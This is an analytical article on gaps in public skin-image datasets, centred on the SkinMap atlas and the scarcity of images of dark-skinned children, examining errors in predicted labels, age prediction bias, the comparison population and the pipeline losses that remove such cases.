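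The scores on SkinMap's internal test images may be too high. Gröger and colleagues describe only the two outside datasets as excluded from the embedding training, so the embedding models may have been trained on the internal test images with captions stating the patient's age and sex. For age, two models from other teams scored slightly lower on PAD-UFES-20 than on the internal images: MONET fell from 0.42 to 0.37 and PanDerm from 0.51 to 0.39. SkinMap fell further, from 0.74 to 0.40, which suggests that part of its advantage came from training on the internal images.

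The team also asked five dermatologists to label 150 cases, and the doctors agreed with the model more than with one another. This is easy to achieve for skin type, because people often judge it differently from the same photograph. The sample was too small to check rare combinations unless the team had deliberately included many of them. A random sample of 150 images from the atlas would probably contain no dark-skinned children.

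### Can predicted labels count a rare group?

Even an accurate model can badly miscount a rare group, because it has so many other people to mislabel. Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, give a formula for the expected count:

predicted count = true members × sensitivity + everyone else × false-assignment rate

Sensitivity is the share of a group's members that the model recognises. The false-assignment rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly puts in the group. In one example, a model recognises 98% of roofs with solar panels and wrongly finds panels on 3% of the others. In a city with 1,000 roofs, 100 of them solar, it would count 98 solar roofs correctly and 27 others wrongly, for a total of 125. More data would not correct the overcount, since a city ten times as large would give a count of 1,250 instead of 1,000.

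The problem is far worse for a group as small as dark-skinned children. For example, a collection of a million images might include 1,500 of these children, and a model might recognise 90% of those images but wrongly count 0.5% of the others as part of the group.

| | Images | Labelled "dark-skinned child" |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned children | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | 4,993 |
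| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,343 |

The count is more than four times the true number, and 79% of the images in the cell do not belong there. Even if the collection had no images of dark-skinned children, the model would still count 5,000.

A rate of 0.5% is not especially pessimistic. Suppose that, as in SkinMap, 3.0% of the images show children and 5.8% show dark skin. Suppose also that separate models for age and skin type are each right 95% of the time for every group, and that their errors are unrelated. The models would then wrongly label about 6,400 images as showing dark-skinned children, or about 0.6% of the images of everyone else: 2,700 of dark-skinned adults, 1,400 of light-skinned children and 2,300 of light-skinned adults.

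Mousavi and colleagues observed the same effect with real images. They ran DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on 3,000 photographs, of which 20 showed women. The program was 96.5% accurate, but only 8% of the people it labelled as women were women. These figures imply that it labelled about 100 people as women and was right about eight of them. With a threshold of 50, an auditor using these labels would wrongly conclude that women were covered. In a set with 200 women among 3,000 people, 52% of those labelled as women were women.

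A predicted count can also be too low, because a model trained on data from few dark-skinned children may rarely predict that combination. If it correctly labelled 10% of the 1,500 and wrongly labelled almost no one else as a dark-skinned child, the predicted count would be about 150.

### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

true share = (predicted share − false-assignment rate) / (sensitivity − false-assignment rate)

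In the example, (0.634% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives 0.15%, the correct answer. But a small error in the false-assignment rate changes the result greatly. If the auditor assumes a rate of 0.5% and the true rate is 0.4%, the estimate is about 380 children. If the true rate is 0.6%, the estimate is about 2,600. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 labelled images, and measuring the sensitivity would take labelled images of dark-skinned children, which the collection may lack.

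Kloos and colleagues also assume that the error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled data. This may be false for 29 datasets whose images were taken with different cameras in different countries.

Another option, called prediction-powered inference, is to label a random sample by hand and use it to correct the predictions. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as the model was not trained on the hand-labelled images. But a random sample of 10,000 images would include only about 15 of the dark-skinned children, so the estimate would still be imprecise.

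Checking whether a group reaches a threshold is easier than estimating its size. Reviewers can check the images labelled as dark-skinned children until they have confirmed 30, which would take about 140 images in the example. If they find fewer than 30, there could still be more among the images with other labels.

Mousavi and colleagues looked for women in sets of photographs by showing people batches of up to 50 and asking whether any showed a woman. A "no" rules out the whole batch, and after a "yes" the software splits the batch in half and repeats the question. In a set of 1,522 photographs with 215 women, confirming that there were at least 50 took 74 questions, compared with 342 when people looked at one photograph at a time. Proving a shortage takes more questions, and a set with 20 women needed 221, or 134 with the help of DeepFace's labels.

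Paid volunteers made few mistakes with faces, but they would find it much harder to judge a patient's age from a close-up of a rash.

### Why predicted ages move towards the middle

SkinMap's age predictions can also be wrong when an image fits two very different ages, because a model trained to minimise squared error will predict an age between them. Suppose a close-up of skin is equally likely to belong to a 5-year-old or a 45-year-old. The best prediction is then 25, an age neither patient has. It is wrong by 20 years either way, which gives an average squared error of 400. Predicting 5 would give an error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, an average of 800.

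*Mind the gap*, a paper on estimating age from brain scans, describes the extreme case. If the images contain no information about age, the model gives everyone the middle age of its training data. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive how far the predictions move in ordinary linear regression:

average predicted age = mean age + R² × (true age − mean age)

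Suppose the mean age is 50. With SkinMap's internal R² of 0.74, the average prediction for 5-year-olds would be about 17, and only children under about 7 would have an average prediction below 18. With the R² of 0.40 from PAD-UFES-20, the average prediction would be 32 for 5-year-olds and 30 for newborns. Individual predictions vary, so the model would still label some patients as children, but it would miss many actual children.

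These numbers are only a rough guide, because SkinMap uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. This usually pulls predictions further towards the middle than ordinary regression does. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, found the same pattern in four other kinds of model, including more complex ones such as random forests. Adding constraints removed most of it but usually made the predictions less accurate overall.

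The effect appears even with faces, which provide much more information about age than a patch of skin. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), models overestimated the ages of people under 20 and underestimated those of people over 60 in every dataset. In the worst one, the average errors were 5.8 years for the younger group and 8.8 years for the older group.

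An auditor who wants to count children could avoid this by training a model to tell children from adults directly, but the model would still make some false assignments.

### Does a matching total show that the counts are right?

Gröger and colleagues checked their imputation by comparing the images that had recorded labels with the full atlas. Children made up 2.8% of the labelled images and 3.0% of the atlas. The team concluded that the unlabelled images do not contain "a hidden reservoir of diversity".

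The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the full atlas includes the labelled images. A model also tends to report a share close to the one in its training data. Suppose it correctly labels 30% of children and wrongly labels 2% of adults as children. It will report 2.8% children if the true share is 2.8%, but only 3.7% if the true share is 6%. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) found that all the methods it compared for estimating such shares tend to do well when the true share is close to the one in the training data. A good match in that case is little evidence of how a method would perform if the unlabelled images were different. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) also warns against simply counting predicted labels for this reason.

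More importantly, the comparison checks the share of each age group and each skin type, but not their combinations. Suppose a model labels all 1,500 dark-skinned children in a dataset as light-skinned, and 1,500 light-skinned adults as dark-skinned. The totals for children and for dark skin stay the same, but the count of dark-skinned children falls to zero.

Gröger and colleagues report accuracy for single attributes but not for combinations. They could test combinations directly on the dark-skinned children in PASSION by hiding the children's recorded ages and skin types, running the probes and counting how many children are assigned the right combination of age and skin type.

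The atlas uses heat maps to show how common each combination is. A cell with 2,000 images would make up 0.18% of the atlas and look almost blank next to one with hundreds of thousands, although it would easily pass a threshold of 30 images. Coverage is measured by absolute count, so an auditor needs the number of images in each cell.

### Looking for gaps without labels

Embeddings can also reveal gaps without any labels for age or skin type. The embeddings form a cloud of points that is crowded where the collection has many similar images and sparse where it has few. Gröger and colleagues measured this cloud in three ways.

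**Novelty** is a measure of how much each year's new images differ from the older ones. For each new image, the team found the most similar images from earlier years and calculated the average distance to them. But distances shrink as a collection grows, even if the new images are just as varied. The team therefore drew random images from the older collection, as many as were new that year, and measured their distances in the same way. They repeated this 200 times and calculated:

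yearly novelty = average distance of new images / average distance of redrawn images

A value near 1 means that the new images are about as different as a random selection of old ones. The measure rose in 2024, mainly because of a large set of total body photographs. Almost all of these showed fair-skinned adults, so the novelty came from the type of picture, not new kinds of patients.

Novelty can also barely rise when a release adds valuable images. If a release of 100,000 images included 100 of dark-skinned children, each three times as far from the older images as usual, the yearly value would rise only from 1 to 1.002. Remaining duplicates can also make new images look more novel than they are, because a redrawn image with a near-copy in the older collection has a very small distance, which lowers the baseline.

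**Density** measures how crowded each part of the cloud is. The team fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the cloud as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and examined the densest and sparsest 2.5% of images. The densest areas were mainly common moles and nearly identical patches of skin. The sparsest areas often contained pictures unrelated to dermatology, damaged images and lesions hidden behind objects. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but a reviewer would have to separate the rare patients from the bad pictures. In this atlas, 2.5% is about 28,000 images, and a fixed percentage would flag some images as sparse even in a perfectly balanced collection.

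Neither the density nor the novelty measure can find patients whom the embedding does not distinguish from others. For example, if the embedding places a close-up of eczema on a dark-skinned child among similar close-ups of adults, the child appears to be in an area with plenty of data.

**Topological holes** are empty areas surrounded by images. To find them, the team connected each image to its nearest neighbours and measured how easy it is to get from one image to another along these connections. This is less affected by noise than a straight-line distance, which becomes unreliable when every point has 1,024 coordinates. They then gradually raised a distance limit, joining all images closer together than the limit. At some point a ring of images may join up around an empty area, and later the limit becomes large enough to fill the ring in. The difference between these two limits is called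 the persistence:

persistence = limit at which the loop fills in − limit at which it first appears

Short-lived loops are usually noise, while persistent ones suggest a real hole. A hole contains no images, so the team looked at the images around its edge to work out what was missing. Images of nail disorders surrounded the most persistent hole, and these disorders were also scarce in the metadata.

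A hole may be empty because no skin condition looks like the images that would fill it, so an expert has to interpret it, as with uncovered patterns. The team's method looks only for loops, so it would miss an empty space enclosed on all sides, like the inside of a ball. It also cannot find a missing group that belongs beyond the edge of the cloud, because there are no images on the far side to complete the loop.

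## Which combinations are missing from public skin-image collections?

Children and people with dark skin are both scarce in SkinMap, and dark-skinned children are scarcer still. Gröger and colleagues compared the atlas with an estimate of the world's dermatology patients:

| | SkinMap images | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| Children (ages 0–17) | 3.0% | 31.2% |
| Dark skin (type V or VI) | 5.8% | 43.8% |

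The atlas would need about ten times its current share of children and more than seven times its share of dark skin to match the comparison population. Skin types II and III make up 78.9% of the images, and people aged 30 to 49 make up 48.4%. The sexes are closer to balanced, although the team says the atlas has too few images of women over 50.

A model predicted most of these labels. At most 2.9% of the images, or about 33,000, came with a recorded skin type, so at least half of the roughly 66,000 images counted as dark skin have a predicted label. But prediction errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap in age. Even if the model correctly labelled only 30% of the children and never labelled an adult as a child, the true share of children would be 10%, still less than a third of the comparison figure.

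### How fair is the comparison?

Gröger and colleagues built the comparison population from a study of outpatient dermatology visits, a study of skin type in an ethnically diverse group, United Nations population estimates and the WHO's standard population. They describe the result as global statistics for dermatology visits, but don't explain how they combined these sources.

The figure for children seems to come not from clinics but from the WHO standard population, a model age structure that researchers use to compare disease rates between countries. In that model, 26.15% of people are under 15 and 8.47% are 15 to 19. Adding three-fifths of the older band, to cover ages 15 to 17, gives 31.2%, which matches the figure in the comparison. Children may make up a larger or smaller share of dermatology patients.

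The figure for dark skin is harder to trace. One of the cited studies found that race only partly predicts Fitzpatrick type, so any worldwide estimate based on race or region is rough. Counting clinic visits would also miss most patients in many African countries, which have fewer than one dermatologist per million people, according to Gottfrois and colleagues.

The larger problem is that one set of percentages cannot suit every disease. If developers applied it to melanoma, 31.2% of their images would have to show children, who very rarely get the disease. For scabies, which is most common among children in poor tropical countries, that share is probably too low. A fairer comparison would be between the patients pictured with each disease and the people who have it.

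Gröger and colleagues accept that skin-cancer archives have good reason to contain few children. But they add that general dermatology collections also have few images of common childhood conditions, such as eczema across different skin types. Children make up many of the patients with these conditions, so this shortage is stronger evidence of a gap, though the team gives no figures for it.

### Where the images are concentrated

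The atlas's heat maps show that most images are of patients aged 30 to 70 with skin types II or III. Gröger and colleagues don't give counts for this group, but the separate shares for age and skin type set a minimum for part of it. Since 78.9% of images show types II or III and 48.4% show people aged 30 to 49, at least 27.3% show both. That is about 310,000 images, compared with at most 34,000 of dark-skinned children.

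Some of this concentration may be an artefact, because predicted ages tend towards the middle. The same error would hide some of the oldest patients. Gröger and colleagues describe elderly people with type VI skin as "effectively invisible" to current models. A summary of ages alone could miss this gap, because skin-cancer collections include many older people with light skin. PASSION does little to fill it, because its organisers focused on children.

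Total body photography adds to the imbalance. The 401,059 images in the ISIC-2024 release, 35% of the atlas, are small crops from whole-body photographs, so one patient can supply many of them. Almost all of the atlas's total body images show adults in Europe or North America with skin types II or III, and most show the trunk or legs.

Doctors often use total body photography to monitor moles in people at high risk of melanoma, which partly explains who appears in the images. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) describes one high-risk group whose images helped train the PanDerm model. In this group, 96.8% of people had already had melanoma. Fair skin was recorded for 85.7% of the group, medium skin for 14.0% and olive skin for 0.3%.

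The atlas would still be short of children and dark skin without ISIC-2024. Even if that release contained neither, removing it would raise the share of children only to 4.6% and the share of dark skin only to 9.0%.

The datasets are also geographically uneven. Only four of the 29 come entirely from Africa, India or South America: PASSION from Africa, DermaCon-IN from India, PAD-UFES-20 from Brazil and HIBA from Argentina. Together they have 13,528 images, or 1.2% of the atlas. Some collections gathered from websites and journals also include patients from these regions. Gröger and colleagues found that images of dark skin often come from Western datasets. An adult at an American hospital and a child in Malawi may have the same dark skin type, but they are likely to have different diseases and to appear in different kinds of photograph.

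### How many images show dark-skinned children?

Gröger and colleagues call the cell for children with type V or VI skin "effectively empty". PASSION's own figures allow a rough check.

| | Patients | Images | Images per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 985 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| Guinea | 384 | 480 | 1.3 |
| Malawi | 261 | 2,150 | 8.2 |
| Tanzania | 23 | 86 | 3.7 |
| Total | 1,653 | 4,901 | 3.0 |

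All the patients from Malawi and Tanzania were children, and they account for 2,236 images. Gottfrois and colleagues do not publish a table of age by skin type, but they report that 429 of the 986 test images (43.5%) show skin of type V or VI. If the same share applies to these 2,236 images, about 970 of them show skin of type V or VI.

Madagascar and Guinea also contributed children. The University of Basel's *AI-supported dermatology* describes an earlier version of the collection, with about 1,300 patients, two thirds of them under 18. If that share holds for all 1,653 patients, about 1,100 are children, some 820 of them in Madagascar and Guinea. Patients in those two countries have an average of 1.9 images each, so these children would add about 1,600 images. PASSION would then have about 3,800 images of children, roughly 1,700 of them showing dark skin.

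These estimates assume that age and skin type are independent within PASSION, which is doubtful because most patients in Guinea have type VI skin. If all of Guinea's images showed dark skin, the share of images showing dark skin in the other three countries would be about 37%, and the estimate for Malawi and Tanzania would fall from 970 to about 840.

SkinMap also seems to include fewer PASSION images than the full collection. Gröger and colleagues list 4,145, although the country totals beside that number add up to 4,901. If the missing images are a random selection, the atlas has between 700 and 1,400 PASSION images of dark-skinned children. These make up only 0.06% to 0.12% of all images in the atlas, but they would still far exceed a threshold of 30 images.

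A researcher with access to PASSION's records could quickly make a direct count, which would be better than any of these estimates. The records are not openly posted. Gottfrois and colleagues told reviewers they planned to control access because the collection includes medical images of children. Knowing who has the data would also let them contact users if a patient withdrew consent.

The collection has far fewer children than images. The 970 images from Malawi and Tanzania may show only about 120 dark-skinned children, because doctors in Malawi took more than eight photographs per patient. The whole collection may include around 480 children. Extra photographs of the same child show the rash from other angles, but not how it varies between children.

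Few diseases are well represented, either. PASSION includes 44 conditions, but eczema, fungal infections and scabies account for 1,464 of the 1,653 patients (89%). Of the 189 patients with other conditions, 121 came from Malawi or Tanzania, where all the patients were children. If the same 43.5% of those children had dark skin, there would be about 50 of them. If age, skin type and disease are all independent, the whole collection would have about 140 dark-skinned children with scabies. That estimate covers everyone under 18, so the number of two-year-olds is smaller.

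Other datasets may contribute more dark-skinned children. In SCIN, the collection of pictures from the public, 8.5% of images show type V skin and 5.7% show type VI, according to *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025). If those shares apply to the 5,033 SCIN images in SkinMap, about 700 show dark skin, some of them possibly of children. But PASSION is the only one of the 29 datasets that Gröger and colleagues describe as paediatric.

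Relying on one source has drawbacks even when there are enough images. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged four datasets and recorded which of 48 visible signs each image showed. PASSION supplied 19% of the records but 92.4% of those with scratch marks, an important clue to itchy diseases such as scabies.

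Differences in labelling may explain some of that imbalance. For PASSION, a language model extracted the signs from experts' captions, whereas two of the other datasets already had labels for a fixed list of signs. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the merged data could associate scratch marks with the phones, lighting and skin types in PASSION. It might then misread scratch marks on a patient photographed elsewhere.

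### Which diseases are missing?

Gröger and colleagues also measured how the range of diseases has grown. They matched diagnoses to codes in ICD-10, a WHO classification of diseases, and calculated the percentage of codes that had appeared by each year. The percentage is still rising for skin types I and II, though more slowly than before, but it has stayed close to zero for types V and VI.

Coverage that is "close to zero" can still include many skin conditions. Fitzpatrick17k alone has images of 112 conditions on type V skin, but that could be a very small percentage of the thousands of codes in ICD-10, most of which are unrelated to skin. A group with fewer images will also show fewer diseases, even if its patients have the same mix of illnesses as everyone else.

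The range of diseases shown on dark skin in public collections is still narrow, and adding more images of dark skin has not widened it much. DDI, PASSION and DermaCon-IN all came out between 2022 and 2025, and all three include many patients with brown or dark skin. PASSION covers common conditions by design, which helps developers who want to diagnose those conditions but adds few new ones.

Duplicates can also make coverage of dark skin look better than it is. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images that have detailed descriptions of visible signs. Removing duplicates cut the number of images of dark skin by 43%, from 424 to 242, and of light skin by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176.

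Gröger and colleagues also want new collections to fill the gap in images of healthy dark skin. A model needs these images to learn which variations are normal. For example, dark lines along the nails are common and usually harmless in people with dark skin, but a similar line can be an early sign of melanoma. Nail diseases are also scarce throughout the atlas, so a developer training a model to tell harmless nail lines from dangerous ones on dark skin would have few images of either healthy dark skin or nail disease.

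#### Diagnoses that appear only once

Some diagnoses appear in images from only one year. Gröger and colleagues list 16 such diagnosis codes, with 2,474 images in total, and 13 of the codes appear only in 2020. The largest are an unspecified viral rash (1,308 images), an unspecified sexually transmitted disease (436) and allergic reactions to plants (325). Scarlet fever, which mainly affects children, has 35 images. If dark skin were as common in these images as in the atlas overall, two of the 35 would show it.

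Gröger and colleagues call this "lost knowledge", but the list shows only that codes disappeared, and the diseases may still be in the data. "Unspecified" codes are catch-all categories, so a later dataset could include the same infections under more precise names. Freckles are on the list with one image, but in a million skin pictures, most freckles probably have another code or no code at all. The team names PAD-UFES-20 as an example of a release that can cause this pattern, but it covers only six diagnoses, and none of them is on the list.

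There is stronger evidence that public collections rely on a few sources. A large share of the images of benign growths and melanomas comes from the ISIC challenges and Derm1M, a collection of 412,038 images from educational material on the web. If either source stopped growing, far fewer new images of these conditions would become available.

#### More images, but little more variety

Between 2017 and 2025, researchers released more than a million new images, yet the atlas's yearly novelty measure stayed near the level expected from resampling existing ones. Tumours and other growths dominate the recent releases. Novelty is low for the many images of benign growths and melanomas. It is high for images filed under general symptoms and signs, but there are few of them.

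Gröger and colleagues conclude that collecting more images of the same kind brings diminishing returns, but their measure supports only the narrower claim that new images are about as varied as the old ones. A developer could still use the new images, for instance, to estimate a model's accuracy on common moles more precisely.

Small, targeted collections could still be useful despite the plateau. PASSION came out in 2024, the same year as the 401,059 total body photographs. Those photographs outnumber PASSION's images in the atlas by 97 to one, so PASSION could hardly have changed that year's average.

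### Melanoma on dark skin

Scabies is common among dark-skinned children but rare in public image collections. Melanoma on dark skin is rare in both patients and the collections. The shortage of images still matters, since melanoma is more often fatal in people with dark skin, partly because doctors tend to find it later. A larger share of their melanomas also grow on the palms or soles or under the nails, and nail images are scarce.

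*Bias in Dermatological Datasets* (Ruga, Zumpano and colleagues, 2025) searched public collections for melanomas and moles on type V or VI skin. Filtering the ISIC archive by skin type returned ten images of type V and one of type VI, none of which showed a melanoma. (PAD-UFES-20 has the same two counts, so the figures may have been mixed up.) ISIC rarely records skin type, so its unlabelled images could include melanomas on dark skin.

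Fitzpatrick17k yielded nine usable melanomas and six moles after repeated views of the same spot were discarded. These numbers are uncertain, because the skin-type counts reported with them add up to 4,316 images rather than the dataset's 16,577. Possibly only growths were counted. If other relevant images were left out, the melanoma count is too low.

Ruga and colleagues cite another team that gathered 37 images of melanoma on dark skin. DDI has 207 images of type V or VI skin, 48 of which show malignant growths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. Those 48 include other cancers, so fewer than 48 are melanomas. PAD-UFES-20 has 52 melanomas across all skin types, but among its images with a recorded skin type, at most 11 show type V or VI skin with any diagnosis.

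In Germany, it would be hard to collect many more images from patients with dark skin in the usual way. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* enrolled 1,716 adults with suspected melanoma at eight university hospitals between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 1,011 had type II skin and six had dark skin (three type V and three type VI). The low numbers reflect both Germany's population and the lower risk of melanoma in people with dark skin, but the study doesn't show how much each contributes. At that rate, the hospitals would have to enrol about 28,600 patients to include 100 with dark skin, and many of those 100 would not have melanoma.

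## Why do these combinations go missing?

A dark-skinned child with scabies can be left out of a public dataset at any of several steps. The child usually has to see a dermatologist, someone has to take a photograph, and a parent has to agree to its use. Someone then has to record the child's age, skin type and a diagnosis that the dataset's organisers accept, and the organisers have to release that information with the picture.

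### Seeing a dermatologist

Skin disease affects up to 87% of children in parts of Africa, according to Gottfrois and colleagues, yet many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people. Kenya has just over 30 dermatologists for 54 million people, according to *Why your skin is paying the price for Kenya's specialist crisis* (Njaaga, 2026). If each saw 40 patients a day for 250 days a year, they could manage about 300,000 visits, or one visit a year for every 180 Kenyans.

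Low-income countries average 3.7 dermatologists per million people and high-income countries average 50.5, according to a survey of dermatology leaders in 158 countries reported in Practical Dermatology's *Global Study Maps Wide Disparities in Access to Dermatologic Care* (2026). Many low-income countries could still have fewer than one per million. On average, 79% of a country's dermatologists work in cities, so rural patients have even fewer nearby.

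Many patients see someone other than a dermatologist for skin problems. The leaders named primary care doctors as the main providers of skin care as often as they named dermatologists. In a national sample of US doctors' visits, only 29.3% of children with skin problems saw a dermatologist, according to *Patterns and determinants of pediatric dermatologic care in the United States* (2023). White children, those with private insurance and those in metropolitan areas were more likely to see one. When a family doctor treats a child's eczema, the case is unlikely to end up in a dermatology archive.

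*Pediatric Skin Disease Frequencies and Dermatology Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Quan, Garcia-Creighton and colleagues, 2026) covers 536,776 patients with at least one of five skin conditions at eight US children's hospitals. For each condition, a low proportion of the Black children saw a dermatologist. The team could not tell whether the rest lacked care or didn't need a specialist. Either way, fewer Black children reached the clinics that supply most dermatology images.

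### Photographs and diagnoses

Much of the public data comes from skin-cancer research, which mainly concerns older, light-skinned adults. The ISIC archive is the largest dermoscopic collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and most of its images show lighter skin, according to *DermAI* (2025). In a biopsy, a doctor removes a piece of skin for a pathologist to examine. This gives a reliable label for a suspected melanoma, but doctors usually diagnose scabies and eczema by looking at the skin. A collection that accepts only biopsied cases will therefore miss most patients with these two conditions.

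Combinations can go missing even when a dataset's organisers want diversity. Stanford researchers chose the images in DDI to cover the full range of skin types, but they included only diagnoses that a pathologist had confirmed.

Billing records suggest that dermatologists also biopsy some groups of patients more often than others. *Outpatient Dermatology Productivity Measures by Patient Race, Sex, and Age* (Orenstein, Barbieri and colleagues, 2025) examined 89,656 adult visits at three US academic practices. Visits by Black, Asian and younger patients generated less billable work, and biopsies and the removal of precancerous spots accounted for much of the difference. An archive of biopsied skin would probably over-represent older white patients even if every biopsied patient were equally likely to be included.

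### Consent and privacy

Gröger and colleagues suggest that stricter consent and privacy rules for children's images also contribute to the gap, but they don't measure the effect. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that ethics boards waived individual consent for several chest X-ray datasets, including the children's set VinDr-PCXR, so a patient's age doesn't rule out a waiver. Everyone in BCN20000, a dermoscopic collection from Barcelona, gave informed consent. Boards may grant waivers more readily for X-rays because they don't show a recognisable face.

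A parent may have to consent both to a photograph of their child's skin and to its publication, and could reasonably allow the photograph but refuse to have it published. For *A Prospective Observational Study of Infantile Dermatoses*, doctors in rural north India obtained parents' consent both to photograph a baby's nappy rash and to publish the picture.

Privacy measures remove some images, or parts of them, even after the family has agreed. The organisers of PASSION cropped or painted over identifying features and avoided showing private parts of the body that the disease had not affected. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) used hospital photographs from 2014 to 2024, after at least two reviewers had checked them for identifying details and removed the ones they flagged.

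These precautions protect patients, but they probably remove more images of some diseases than of others. In the Indian study, 14% of the infants had eczema and 12.5% had nappy rash. Its photographs show eczema on a baby's cheeks and forehead, and nappy rash on the genitals and thighs. These are the areas that a privacy reviewer would be most likely to crop or remove.

### What organisers record and release

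Hardly any of SkinMap's images came with a skin type label. Gröger and colleagues argue that missing metadata hides the shortage of dark-skinned patients but doesn't cause it. Their argument is reasonable for training data, but a developer cannot test a model on dark-skinned children without knowing which patients they are.

Errors and unusual entries cause further losses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found an X-ray of a patient whose recorded age was 238 and treated the age as missing. It also treated every sex other than male or female as missing, so those patients dropped out of any comparison by sex. Fitzpatrick17k and DDI lacked patient identifiers, so the paper could not split them by patient.

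A case can also pass all the earlier steps and never become public. *Skin of Color in Pediatric Dermatology* examined the 2019 records and photographs of 411 children with skin problems at an emergency department in Bologna. Of the 109 children with skin of colour, 22% (about 24) had scabies. A paediatric dermatologist had seen all of them. None of SkinMap's 29 collections comes from that department.

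Many datasets instead reuse pictures that are already online. About 54% of SkinMap's images come from websites, teaching collections and journals. An atlas editor needs a few clear examples of each disease, however common it is, which may be why the atlas-based Fitzpatrick17k has at most 653 images of any condition. If the clearest available examples show light skin, every dataset that copies the atlas will have the same gap. Gröger and colleagues found several overlaps between these sources, including one between the two largest, Derm1M and the images from PubMed journals.

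### How modest losses multiply

The next table uses invented rates to follow 1,000 light-skinned adults and 1,000 dark-skinned children, all with a skin disease. At each step, the children are at least three quarters as likely as the adults to get through.

| Step | Adults who pass | Adults left | Children who pass | Children left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a dermatologist | 80% | 800 | 60% | 600 |
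| Have a photograph taken | 80% | 640 | 60% | 360 |
| Consent, or have a parent consent | 90% | 576 | 70% | 252 |
| Get a diagnosis the dataset accepts | 90% | 518 | 70% | 176 |
| Have age and skin type recorded | 80% | 415 | 60% | 106 |
| Appear in the public release | 90% | 373 | 70% | 74 |

The dataset ends up with five times as many of the adults, although no single step excludes most of the children.

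Suppose the lower rates for photographs, consent and release apply to all children, and the other three lower rates apply to everyone with dark skin. Then 169 of 1,000 light-skinned children and 163 of 1,000 dark-skinned adults would reach the dataset. Either set of lower rates alone cuts the number by more than half, and the two together cut it by 80%.

In this example, age and skin type are still independent in the finished dataset, so an auditor could correctly estimate the number of dark-skinned children from the marginal shares. If a real collection has far fewer of these children than estimated, something else must have affected the combination. For instance, the organisers may have recruited their dark-skinned patients through a study of melanoma in adults.

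#### When losses overlap

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one describes the patients who passed the previous step. Suppose instead that, of all families, 40% live too far from a dermatologist and 40% would refuse consent because they cannot read the form. Multiplying 60% by 60% gives an estimate of 36% getting through both steps. But if the same families face both problems, 60% get through, and the product overstates the loss. If no family faces both, only 20% get through, and the product understates it.

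These losses probably overlap to some extent. *The Impact of Pediatric Dermatologic Conditions on Mental Health in Underserved Communities* lists insurance, transport, waiting times, referrals and language among the barriers for children in the United States, and a poor rural family could easily face several of these. If the children's rates in the table applied to all 1,000 children and the losses overlapped completely, 600 would reach the dataset instead of 74. A hospital could measure its actual rates by following a group of patients from their first visit to the release of the data.

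### Rare in the clinic or only in the data?

Some combinations are scarce because few such patients exist, while others are common in clinics but scarce in datasets. Eczema in Black children is an example of the second kind. The hospitals in Quan and colleagues' study recorded it in 10,469 of every 100,000 Black children, compared with 3,099 of every 100,000 white children. Infantile hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels that appears in babies, is an example of the first kind. The hospitals recorded it in 290 of every 100,000 Black children, compared with 764 of every 100,000 white children.

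At these rates, Black children would make up 77% of the eczema cases but only 28% of the hemangioma cases in a hospital that treated equal numbers of Black and white children. If 28% of the hospital's published images of each disease showed Black children, that share would match its hemangioma patients but be far too low for eczema.

These are rates of recorded diagnoses, which also depend on access to care. Quan and colleagues counted a child as having eczema after one visit to a dermatologist or two visits to other clinics. They would not have counted a child who saw a family doctor about eczema only once. Because Black children saw dermatologists less often, the study may have missed more of them. The hospitals' patients may also differ from other American children.

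The difference in hemangiomas is probably real, since *Influencing Factors Associated With Infantile Hemangioma* also reports a higher risk in white populations than in African and Asian ones. That paper gives a worldwide prevalence of about 2.8%, much higher than either rate in the hospital study. This may be partly because the hospital study included older children, whose hemangiomas may have faded.

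As with eczema, rarity cannot explain the lack of pictures of scabies in dark-skinned children. Scabies was the most common diagnosis among the children with skin of colour in Bologna, and significantly more frequent than among the white children. Doctors in an ordinary European hospital were seeing these patients regularly.

### Does a shortage of dermatologists explain the gap?

Gröger and colleagues wanted to refute the claim that missing data merely reflect a shortage of dermatologists, so they compared SkinMap with what they describe as dermatology visits. This approach is sound because people who never see a dermatologist are missing from both the visits and the images, so any gap between the two must have arisen after the appointment.

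However, their main figures don't seem to describe visits. The 31.2% for children probably comes from the WHO standard population. The 43.8% for dark skin exactly matches the combined share of types V and VI in a 2014 survey by He, McCulloch and colleagues, *Self-reported pigmentary phenotypes and race are significant but incomplete predictors*, and the 84.1% for types III to VI also matches.

A survey by He and colleagues asked 3,386 adults in the United States how their skin reacted to half an hour of sun. The researchers reached some of them through social media and deliberately recruited people from ethnic minorities. When participants compared their inner wrist with a colour chart, 77.5% chose one of the two lightest shades and only 3.4% chose the darkest. Many of the people in the 43.8% would therefore not look dark-skinned in a photograph, which is what annotators and models usually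 use to assign skin type.

Gröger and colleagues cite a billing study by Orenstein and colleagues that covers clinic visits at three American practices. Black patients made 11.7% of the visits, about twice the share of dark skin in SkinMap (5.8%). The comparison is rough because race is not skin type and three American practices cannot represent the world.

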